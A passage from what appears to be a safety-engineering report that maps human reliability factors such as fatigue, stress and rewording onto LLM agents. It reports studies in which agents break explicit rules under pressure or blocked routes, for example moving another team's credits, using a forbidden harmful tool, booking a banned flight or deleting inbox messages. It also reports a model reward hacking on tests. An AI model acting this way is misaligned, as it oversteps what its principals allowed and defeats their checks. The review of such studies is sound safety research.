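An agent's own earlier mistakes can also make it perform worse when they remain in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of 100 common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had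 made an error in more than half of its runs.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total. If a model had wrongly reached 40 and the next number was 7, 47 counted as correct. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on, so the decline was not just the result of early errors carrying over into later totals.

To find the cause of the decline in accuracy, Sinha and colleagues wrote the history themselves, setting what share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline had to come from length, and models with more than 200 billion weights showed almost none. When it had errors, accuracy was lower, and it fell further as the share of errors increased. Larger models were no less affected by the errors. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest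 it happens because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

People usually get better at a simple task with practice, and they often slow down after noticing an error. A tired person may make several errors in a row, but tiredness causes all of them. When an agent self-conditions, its earlier errors themselves make the next one more likely, and correcting them in the record makes it less likely again.

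Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, and training that rewards correct results may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. Since most agents now reason before they act, this form of the problem may be largely solved for simple sums, but it is harder to say whether that holds for real work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the ability to do better, and the annotations don't separate the two explanations.

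Telling a model to check its earlier work was a poor remedy. Some models improved at first but then ran out of context sooner because the checks took up space, and others made arithmetic errors in the checks.

### Number of steps, length of text or failed attempts?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, September 2026) seems to show agents tiring. Mittal tested nine models on made-up tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last. Part of that fall may come from errors carried forward, because one wrong balance makes later balances wrong even if the model does every later sum correctly. Most of the models were also small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

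Mittal found that each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36 percent when the agent saw the full history, and by half when it saw only a shortened one. This does not establish Mittal's conclusion that the decline is caused by the number of steps and not the length of the text. Shortening the history also removed the model's earlier reasoning, and losing that useful information could have outweighed any benefit from having less to read. In Sinha and colleagues' task, where only the latest total matters, models did better when they saw only the most recent turns. Shortening the history can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the agent still needs what was removed.

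Newer models show a different symptom. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four leading open models with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models answered difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents. On BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, GLM-4.7 ended 58 percent of its runs by giving up or by giving a wrong answer that it had called uncertain in its reasoning. These runs ended long before the window was full. Many failures on easier questions ended the same way, including failures on questions that the same model usually got right.

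Such endings became more common as failed attempts accumulated in the context. They were more frequent in runs where more of the steps had made no progress, even among runs of similar length, and in longer runs, even when the share of failed steps was similar. Hard questions produce both long runs and failures, so these patterns don't prove that the context causes the endings. Xia and colleagues therefore also tried telling the model to continue searching, up to twice, when a run ended this way. The share of such endings fell only from 58.2 to 57.8 percent. Shortening the context had a far larger effect.

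A person who gives up after 20 failed searches might well be called tired or discouraged. An agent differs in that an engineer can delete the record of its failures, and it then takes the next step as if they had not happened. Xia and colleagues left out the leading closed models because the developers of those models hide the reasoning, so it is unclear how often the strongest agents of late 2026 stop early.

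### Rest and a change of shift

The two kinds of decline differ in most of the respects that matter to a safety engineer:

| | Tired operator | Agent with a poor context |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too little sleep, the body clock, long periods of attention | Long input, irrelevant text, earlier errors and failed attempts |
| Time course | Minutes for monitoring, hours or days for lack of sleep | Depends on the text added; an idle agent doesn't decline |
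| Warning signs | Drowsiness, slower reactions, missed signals | Repeated failed commands, files read twice, vaguer commands |
| Remedy | A break, sleep or another person | A trimmed, summarised or new context |
| What the remedy costs | Time and staff | Some or all of what the agent learned during the run |

Warning signs are easier to use in agents than in human operators. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept six hours or less a night for two weeks became as impaired on some tests as people kept awake for one or two nights, yet were largely unaware of it. A supervisor who asks operators whether they are fit to continue may therefore get a misleading answer. An ordinary program can measure the length of an agent's context and count repeated commands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists another warning sign, in which the agent retries something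 its own notes record as a failure.

The remedies differ even more. An operator who comes back from a break still knows which pump was vibrating, but an agent with a new context has no information about the pump unless someone passes it on. Starting a new context is therefore less like a break than a shift change in which the new worker has only the last one's notes. HRA already covers poor communication at shift turnover, which Whaley and colleagues place under work processes, a separate factor from fitness for duty.

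An agent's handover note is usually a summary produced by compaction, in which the model condenses its earlier steps into a short text that replaces them in the context. When Xia and colleagues had GLM-4.7 do this every time its context reached 32,000 tokens, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 34 to 49 percent, and inconclusive endings almost disappeared. The agent also made more than twice as many tool calls, and 42 percent of its runs now ended without an answer because they reached a limit. Some of the gain must have come from the extra searching, though the model had not done this searching when it was merely told to continue.

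Another method hands parts of the search to sub-agents, each of which starts with a fresh context and reports only its conclusions. How it compares with the other six methods tested depends on the model. It raised Qwen3.5's accuracy on BrowseComp from 35 to 54 percent, the best result of the seven. For GLM-4.7, it had the lowest average accuracy of the seven across the three benchmarks, though it still beat leaving the context alone.

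Summaries can drop facts the agent needs. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a search in which a summary made at a fixed interval interrupted the agent's reasoning and dropped four facts it had already verified, so it had to guess. Waiting until the context is nearly full avoids such interruptions, but the agent then works with outdated and mistaken text for longer.

Losing a prohibition is worse than losing a fact. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting messages from a real inbox despite an instruction to ask first. Yue said that the inbox's size had triggered compaction and that the summary had dropped the instruction. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping safety rules out of the text that the model summarises and adding them back after every compaction. They can also have the agent write its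 findings to files that it can reread.

### Faults in the service

A fresh run can still go badly if something is wrong with the computers that run the model. In a September 2025 incident report, Anthropic described three overlapping faults that had made its Claude models worse over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers configured for a different context length. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but after a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

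From the outside, this could easily look like fatigue, since the same model with the same prompt did worse in one week than in another. But rest would not have helped, and a new context would have helped only if it happened to reach a healthy server. After one request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. Suppose an agent fails 2 percent of its tasks on a healthy server and 10 percent on a faulty one. If 16 percent of requests are misrouted, the average failure rate is about 3.3 percent, but a user whose requests all go to the faulty server sees 10 percent.

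Server load can also change an agent's output, even when nothing has malfunctioned. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times with the random choice of words switched off, and got 80 different answers. The number of requests a server processes together slightly alters the rounding in its calculations, which can be enough to change a word. Answers may therefore differ during busy hours, but this mechanism doesn't make them worse on average.

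### What should replace fatigue on the worksheet?

An analyst should drop fatigue as a factor for agents, because calling the problem fatigue leads people to the wrong remedies, such as limiting an agent's hours or replacing it with another copy halfway through the night. These remedies don't help if the new copy receives the old context, and they are unnecessary if each task starts with a clean context.

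The most useful replacement for fatigue is a factor for the condition of the context, covering its length, the amount of irrelevant text, and the errors and failed attempts in it. Length alone would be a poor measure because a short summary that omits a safety rule can be more dangerous than a long record that contains it. Engineers can measure the effects by running the same task with a clean history, a padded one, and one with errors inserted. The multiplier for earlier errors would be about 1 for the Qwen3 reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' task, but it could be much larger for other models and tasks, so each model version needs its own tests.

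The analyst should treat service faults as equipment failures and estimate how often they occur and how long they last. Plant staff could check for them by regularly giving the agent a few tasks with known answers.

Fatigue should stay on the worksheet for people who supervise agents. An operator who watches a mostly reliable agent for rare errors has much the same job as Mackworth's subjects, and is likely to get worse at it within the first hour.

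## Do threats and pressure affect an agent as stress affects a person?

Safety engineers expect operators to make more errors when they are stressed or tired. People also put pressure on language models by threatening them, setting deadlines or writing that a career depends on the answer. On average, threats barely change an agent's accuracy, but some kinds of pressure greatly change its conduct, meaning whether it keeps to the rules while trying to get the right result.

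### What analysts mean by stress

SPAR-H multiplies the probability of error by 2 for high stress and by 5 for extreme stress. It treats moderate stress as ordinary, partly because a little stress may help an operator. The older THERP handbook also doubles the probability when stress is very low, as when an operator has almost nothing to do. For high and extreme stress, it uses the same multipliers as SPAR-H if a skilled person is following a procedure step by step, and multipliers twice as large for a beginner. If the work involves handling several decisions at once, THERP sets a skilled person's error probability under extreme stress at 0.25, whatever it was before.

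These figures are rough. Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* because the method's manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from.

Psychologists don't agree on what stress is. A NASA review by Staal (2004), *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, describes one tradition that defines stress by its causes, such as noise, heat or a heavy workload, and another that defines it by the person's response. Staal prefers a 1976 definition based on how demanding the situation seems, how able the person feels to cope, and how much coping matters to them. Any agent with a tight deadline is under stress if stress is defined by its causes. To apply the definition Staal prefers, one would have to know how the situation seems to the agent, which nobody can observe directly. It is easier to ask whether the same pressures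 have the same effects on agents as on people.

### The inverted U

Many textbooks say that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and worse when a person is either drowsy or panicking, so a graph of performance against arousal looks like an upside-down U. The idea goes back to a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who trained mice to enter a white doorway by giving them an electric shock when they chose a black one. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the doorways were easy to tell apart, but a medium shock worked best when the difference was harder to see.

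Yerkes and Dodson's experiment is weak evidence for a law of human performance, because they used only a few mice at each shock level and measured how fast the mice learned, not how well a trained animal performed. Later psychologists, notably Donald Hebb in 1955, generalized the result into a curve of arousal against performance. Staal discusses this curve under the heading "The Infamous Inverted U".

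The inverted-U curve is also hard to refute, because a crew that does worse under stress can be said to have passed the peak, and one that does better can be said not to have reached it. Only measurements at three or more levels of stress can count against the theory. In 2003 Lori Muse, Stanley Harris and Hubert Feild reviewed 52 studies of stress at work. Nearly half had found that performance simply fell as stress rose, and very few had found an inverted U. The reviewers thought most of the studies covered too narrow a range of stress to be a fair test. An analyst therefore has better grounds for penalising severe stress than for assuming that mild stress helps.

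An agent doesn't become drowsy when little is happening, so the left-hand side of the curve has no obvious counterpart in agents. Researchers can test the right-hand side by increasing the pressure and counting the errors.

### Threats, tips and correct answers

The claim that emotional appeals help language models comes from EmotionPrompt, a method that Cheng Li, Jindong Wang and colleagues published in 2023. They added sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary prompts and tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 45 tasks. They reported a relative improvement of 8 percent on one set of tasks and 115 percent on another, from the BIG-Bench collection. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because random guessing scores 0 on the BIG-Bench scale and human experts score 100, so a rise from 2 to 4.3 would count as an improvement of 115 percent.

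The idea spread, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin remarked that models tend to do better when threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* They gave five models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini) 198 PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, all multiple-choice. Each model answered each question 25 times with a plain prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions. Some threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy or shut the model down. Others offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars, or appealed to the user's career. The longest cast the model as someone who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment.

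None of these additions reliably improved scores. On GPQA, 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and on MMLU-Pro 10 were, where chance alone would produce about two in each set. Most of the effects were small, and some raised scores while others lowered them. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost 10 percentage points and did nothing comparable for the other models. The shutdown threat, written as an email between two researchers, sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on those questions. The models often discussed the email and never answered the question, so the lower scores don't show an effect like stress.

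Accuracy on individual questions changed much more than the averages did, rising by as much as 36 percentage points or falling by as much as 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which questions an addition would help. Some of these swings may be due to chance. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two batches of 25 answers will typically differ by about 14 points even when the prompts are identical, and a gap of 36 points will appear in about one in a hundred such comparisons. Hundreds of questions would therefore produce a few gaps that large by chance. Retesting the questions with the largest swings would show how many are real.

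### Emotional framing

The Wharton models are now old, but *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with newer ones. The researchers put a short sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. One angry example was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" For the three main models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy usually stayed close to what it was without the added sentence. It varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions. On that benchmark, an emotion that raised one model's accuracy could lower another's.

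Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength of the emotion on medical exam questions, from "I am afraid" to "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid". Testing for an inverted U requires this kind of variation. Accuracy hardly changed, with no peak at the middle level and no collapse at the highest.

GPT-4o wrote the sentences for the main experiment, so the small effects might have come from artificial-sounding prose. To check, four graduate students wrote their own sentences for 250 medical questions, of which 219 could be scored. Qwen3-14B did about equally well with the students' sentences and GPT-4o's. But the students' sentences were fairly restrained ("I'm really worried about this medical situation"), and a frightened user in a real emergency might write something quite different.

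The same team then used a method called EmotionRL to try to choose the best emotion for each question. They ran every training question with all six emotions and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict from a question's content which emotion was most likely to work, and used its prediction for each new question. On five benchmarks, this matched or beat the average result of using one fixed emotion. The result suggests that some of the variation between questions is predictable, but not that the emotion itself makes the difference. A network that chose among six neutral sentences might have done as well, but the experiment did not test this.

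Some studies that report large benefits from pressure measure something other than accuracy. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Samancioglu, 2025) tested several threats and an "urgent deadline" and reported "enhancements" of up to 1,336 percent. But that figure is for formal language, and other large gains were in answer length. Longer or more formal answers do not necessarily contain fewer errors, whether a model or a human operator writes them.

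The evidence gives little reason to expect an agent to be less accurate when its user is angry or makes threats. But almost all of it comes from experiments that ask single questions. A small effect on each answer could add up over a hundred steps, and these experiments would not detect that.

### Deadlines, failed attempts and broken rules

Hurry can change what people do as well as how well they do it. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building to give a talk. On the way, the students passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those told they had time to spare, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those told they were late.

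Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked for something similar in agents. In *Instrumental Choices*, they gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks. Each task had an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's credits. They changed one condition at a time and counted how often the agent took the shortcut, which happened in 5.1 percent of the 1,680 runs.

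In the baseline version, agents took the forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. They took it in 4 again when the prompt described the task as critical, and in 3 when it added existential stakes. But when the approved procedure could not succeed, the count rose to 37. In a typical case, the agent tried the approved route, found it blocked and then used the shortcut. In one budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. In the same position, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

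With counts this low, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the wording. If critical stakes had multiplied shortcuts by 5, the factor SPAR-H uses for errors under extreme stress, there would have been about 20 cases, so an effect that large looks very unlikely. If the factor were 2, the expected count would be 8, and the 4 cases observed could easily have occurred by chance.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and harsher test, seems to show a much stronger effect of pressure. It gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task and told them not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages from senders of increasing rank. In the deadline version, the time left shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Averaged over 12 models, agents used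 the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios before any pressure message and in 46.9 percent by the end. When asked, the same models almost always answered that they were not allowed to use it.

The second figure is cumulative, so it would have risen even if the messages had no effect. GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7 percent of scenarios before any pressure. With the same 4.7 percent chance in each of the 13 rounds, it would have used the tool at least once in 46.5 percent of scenarios (1 − 0.953¹³). The measured figure was 46.1 percent, so repetition alone could account for the whole increase for this model.

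Repeated opportunities alone can't explain the rise for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which started at 3.7 percent. If its chance of using the harmful tool had stayed the same in every round, the total would have reached about 39 percent by the end, but it reached 77.8 percent. Something in the later rounds made the model more likely to use the tool, which could have been the urgent messages, the growing record of failures or both. Sehwag and colleagues found that many models switched to the harmful tool straight after a new message, which suggests that the messages mattered. A test with the same failures but only neutral messages would show whether they did.

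In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) distinguish two kinds of pressure. The first is urgent or threatening words. The second arises during the work, as time, steps or working tools run out and the agent has fewer permitted ways to finish. They call this agentic pressure and define it as a property of the situation, not a psychological state of the model.

In one set of tests, high pressure reduced GPT-4o's score for keeping to the rules from 0.711 to 0.545 but raised its task success from 0.609 to 0.690. A stressed human operator, by contrast, usually does worse at the task itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse on both measures. The high-pressure tasks also brought the user's goal into direct conflict with the rules, and some had no permitted solution, so the scores don't isolate the effect of urgency.

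In one of their examples, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane, but the fastest train arrived five hours late. When the request was worded urgently, the agent booked a flight "as an exception"; otherwise, it explained that no permitted route existed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that stakes made no visible difference in their test, but they varied the stakes only when the approved route was open. Urgency may therefore affect an agent mainly when it can't finish the task honestly.

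### A signal of desperation inside the model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens inside a model in such situations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity. They derived a "direction" for each emotion from how its activity differed from that of the others. A direction is a pattern of numbers, and researchers can measure how strongly it is present at any point in a text.

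These directions respond to more than emotional words. In a message where a user mentioned having taken a painkiller, the researchers changed only the dose. As they raised it to a dangerous level, the "afraid" direction grew stronger and the "calm" direction grew weaker. The finding may not be limited to Claude, because *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, by Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, also uses directions for separate emotions in other models.

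Sofroniew and colleagues then gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any general method allowed. The "desperate" direction was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger with each failure. It peaked when the model's reasoning turned to reward hacking, using a trick that would work only for the lists in the test, and faded once the trick had passed the test.

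The researchers tested whether the direction influenced the cheating or only accompanied it by adding it to the model's internal activity, or subtracting it, while the model worked. The model cheated in about 5 percent of runs when they suppressed "desperate" and in about 70 percent when they amplified it. The "calm" direction had the opposite effect. This is good evidence of a causal link, but it doesn't show how much ordinary pressure would raise the rate of cheating, because the researchers set the strength of the direction themselves.

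When "desperate" was amplified, the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning read as calm and methodical. A supervisor used to listening for strain in an operator's voice would find no warning in such text.

Stress in people also lasts, so operators who have just dealt with an emergency may still be tense when they start an unrelated job. In Sonnet 4.5, the directions mostly reflected the text the model was processing at that moment rather than a lasting mood. If so, clearing failed attempts from the context, already a remedy for context rot, might also relieve the pressure immediately.

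None of this shows that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues describe "functional emotions", meaning patterns that affect behaviour as an emotion might, and they leave open whether the model experiences anything. Human writing contains many accounts of desperate people cutting corners, and a model trained on it could have learned to continue a text that way without feeling anything.

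### Deadlines in words and limits on computing

An operator who learns that a tank will overflow in five minutes has to skip some checks to finish in time. A model that reads the same warning in a prompt loses no time, and it does the same amount of calculation for each token whether the deadline is five minutes or five days away. The warning may lead it to reason more briefly, but an instruction to be brief could do the same. *PropensityBench* gave models a final deadline less than an hour away, but there was no actual time limit.

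SPAR-H treats stress and available time as separate factors. An agent's counterpart of available time is its computing budget, which is the amount of text, steps or minutes that the surrounding software allows. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, it reported that accuracy on mathematics rose with the logarithm of the length of the reasoning, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. A smaller budget therefore makes errors more likely even if the prompt never mentions it. A hard limit can also end a run before the agent gives an answer, as happened in many of GLM-4.7's searches.

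In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues found that on some tasks, including simple counting questions with distracting details, models did worse the longer they reasoned. If agents' performance follows anything like an inverted U, rising and then falling, the length of their reasoning is a more promising place to look for it than threats or emotional language.

An agent's behavior can also change when it appears to be running out of room to work, even if it isn't. The software company Cognition reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to take shortcuts and wrap up tasks early when it seemed to be near the end of its context window, although plenty of space remained. Engineers gave the model a much larger window but prevented it from using most of it, and the model then worked normally. Cognition published no error rates, but the remedy changed only how much room the model appeared to have.

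Real time still matters when an agent controls something physical. If a tank will overflow in five minutes and the agent's reasoning and tool calls take six, a correct answer arrives too late. SPAR-H's rule that failure is certain when the available time is inadequate applies unchanged to agents, and engineers can check whether an agent has enough time by measuring how long it takes.

### Could one stress multiplier cover all this?

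A single multiplier would have to stand for effects of very different sizes:

| Test | What changed | What was counted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, school mathematics | An emotional sentence before the question | Wrong answers | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The prompt called the task critical | Forbidden shortcuts | 1 |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | The approved route was blocked | Forbidden shortcuts | 9 |
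| Sehwag and colleagues | Repeated failure and up to 12 urgent messages | Use of the harmful tool | 1.3 to 21 |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | "Desperate" amplified instead of suppressed | Cheating | 14 |

The ranges cover different models, and the range for the mathematics test also covers different emotions. The *PropensityBench* figures include the effect of repetition, so they overstate the effect of pressure. Even so, the effect of emotional language on accuracy and the effect of a blocked route on conduct are too different to average. SPAR-H's factors of 2 and 5 would be too high for the first and too low for the second.

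The models differ even more when the effect of pressure is measured in odds, as in SPAR-H's correction. In *PropensityBench*, Qwen3 8B's rate of harmful tool use rose under pressure from 57.8 to 75.2 percent, which multiplies its odds by about 2. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose from 3.7 to 77.8 percent, which multiplies its odds by about 90. A single multiplier between these two would not be much use for either model.

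An analyst could drop stress as a factor for accuracy, treat computing budget as available time, and estimate a separate error probability for conduct. That probability may depend on how many attempts have failed and, as with reward hacking, on whether the agent has a permitted route or a way to stop. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-route condition with two Gemini models on three tasks, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 runs, as did a reminder of the policy.

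Treating urgency and a blocked honest route as separate factors would still give the wrong result if urgency matters only when the route is blocked. SPAR-H multiplies its factors, so urgency would have the same multiplier whether or not the route was blocked. The NRC's newer IDHEAS-ECA method uses some factors to set a base error probability, then adds up the effects of the others and applies the total to that base. A blocked route could set the base and urgency could modify it, but the modifier would still be the same for every base.

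A small extension of the shortcut experiment could test the assumption that the effects of high stakes and a blocked route multiply. The experiment measured shortcuts under both ordinary and critical stakes when the route was open, but only under ordinary stakes when it was blocked. If the effects multiply, critical stakes should leave the blocked-route rate at about 18 percent, because they made no difference when the route was open. A much higher rate would mean that an analyst has to measure the combination directly.

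## Why can rewording an instruction make an agent fail?

One user asks an agent to "list every pump whose vibration exceeds its limit", and another writes "show me the pumps that are vibrating above their limits". A human operator would do the same job either way. An agent usually does too, but it sometimes succeeds with one wording and fails with the other. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity, a change in results when someone rewords or reformats an instruction without changing its meaning.

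### When a rewording changes the meaning

Many rewordings change the meaning slightly, and an agent that then acts differently may not have made an error. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which differ in meaning if the club is, for example, a sports club. Automatic checks can miss such changes. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) studies robots that follow written instructions. In one case, the reworded instruction had the robot drop an object instead of placing it carefully. A standard similarity score still rated the two instructions 0.93 out of 1, but a language model acting as a judge detected the difference.

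Ambiguity is a separate problem from prompt sensitivity, where there is one right action and the agent should take it however the user phrases the request. If two pumps have stopped and the user writes "restart the pump", the agent should ask which one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a test that uses such requests and counts any action as an error.

### Formatting, typos and paraphrases

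Studies of formatting first drew wide attention to the effect. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model's accuracy on the same task varied by up to 76 percentage points when they changed only details such as capital letters, spaces and separators. In 2024 Moran Mizrahi and colleagues showed that rewording the instructions could change which model performed best, and Anton Voronov and colleagues found that no format was best for every model.

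Leading models have become much less sensitive to formatting, but typos still cause errors. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and checked samples to confirm that the right answer had stayed the same. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of their eight models lost under the worst change of each type, averaged over the tests:

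| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes to words | Extra quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical typo lowers accuracy less. GPT-5 also did very little reasoning in this test, but reasoning may not help much. It made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but when words were changed in the most damaging ways, it only reduced the loss in accuracy from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

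The small losses measured from paraphrasing may understate the effect of rewording by real users, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's tidy, standardised prose could be easier for other models to process than the original question. Real users are unlikely to write that way.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Typos can make an agent fail partly because of how text breaks into tokens. A common word such as "valve" is often a single token, but the misspelling "vlave" may become several tokens that rarely occur together in the training data, so the model has to infer the word from its surroundings. A typo can also end up in an agent's command. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites a fault report in which a misspelling in the user's request turned up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed.

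Uneven training data also plays a part, since a model sees some phrasings thousands of times and others hardly at all. To isolate this cause, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained small models from scratch on the same documents in different wording. One model got the English originals and another got a Spanish translation, and the team kept tokenization equally efficient in both languages. Each model took a school science test in its own language, and the English model scored 71.6 percent and the Spanish one 66.3 percent. A third model, trained on English text that the team had translated into Spanish and back, also scored differently from the first on English tests, although both had learned from the same facts.

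A model may also rely on cues that a rewording changes. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models often chose the river that was shorter by their own figures. The strongest misleading cue was the order of the names. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step relied more on the figures.

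Finally, a model may have memorised a test question in its original wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found that two small models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on questions that another model had reworded. Memorisation could explain the lower scores, but so could changes in the questions' content, since some rewordings added or dropped information.

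Nearly all of this evidence comes from single questions, but an agent that misreads an instruction can carry the misreading into every later step (*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, 2026).

### Fifteen agents and reworded tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They used two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, and the team used the 165 questions in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found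 mistakes in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times in the original wording. The team also gave it five rewordings of each task, written by GPT-4o, and calculated its prompt robustness:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\ 1\right)$$

Here Acc₀ is the agent's accuracy with the original wording and Acc<sub>para</sub> is its accuracy with the rewordings. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of the original tasks and 72 percent of the reworded ones scores 0.9.

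The five original runs show how much results vary when nobody changes the wording. The team summarises this as outcome consistency:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(1 - 4\,\hat{p}_t\,(1 - \hat{p}_t)\bigr)$$

*T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task *t*. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. The team's published scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* are between 0.55 and 0.87, even though the team had switched off random word choice wherever a model allowed it. So if an agent succeeds once and then fails once after a rewording, the rewording may not have caused the failure.

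The agents' scores for prompt robustness ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, with a median of 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the agents by making tools fail, where the median score was 1.00, and by changing the format of dates, names and tool results, where it was 0.96. They find it counterintuitive that the agents handled technical failures well but differed widely in how they handled rephrased instructions.

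A robustness score of 0.9 can correspond to very different increases in errors. If an agent's success rate falls from 80 to 72 percent, it makes 1.4 times as many errors. If the rate falls from 99 to 89.1 percent, the score is still 0.9, but the agent makes almost 11 times as many errors. A safety analyst needs to know how much the error rate rises, because HRA multiplies error probabilities, not success rates.

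Besides paraphrasing the instructions, the rewordings included typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, because GPT-4o was told to imitate real users. The test therefore mixes changes that *Brittlebench* separates. Some rewordings also changed the task. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant.

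### Did the agents see the faults?

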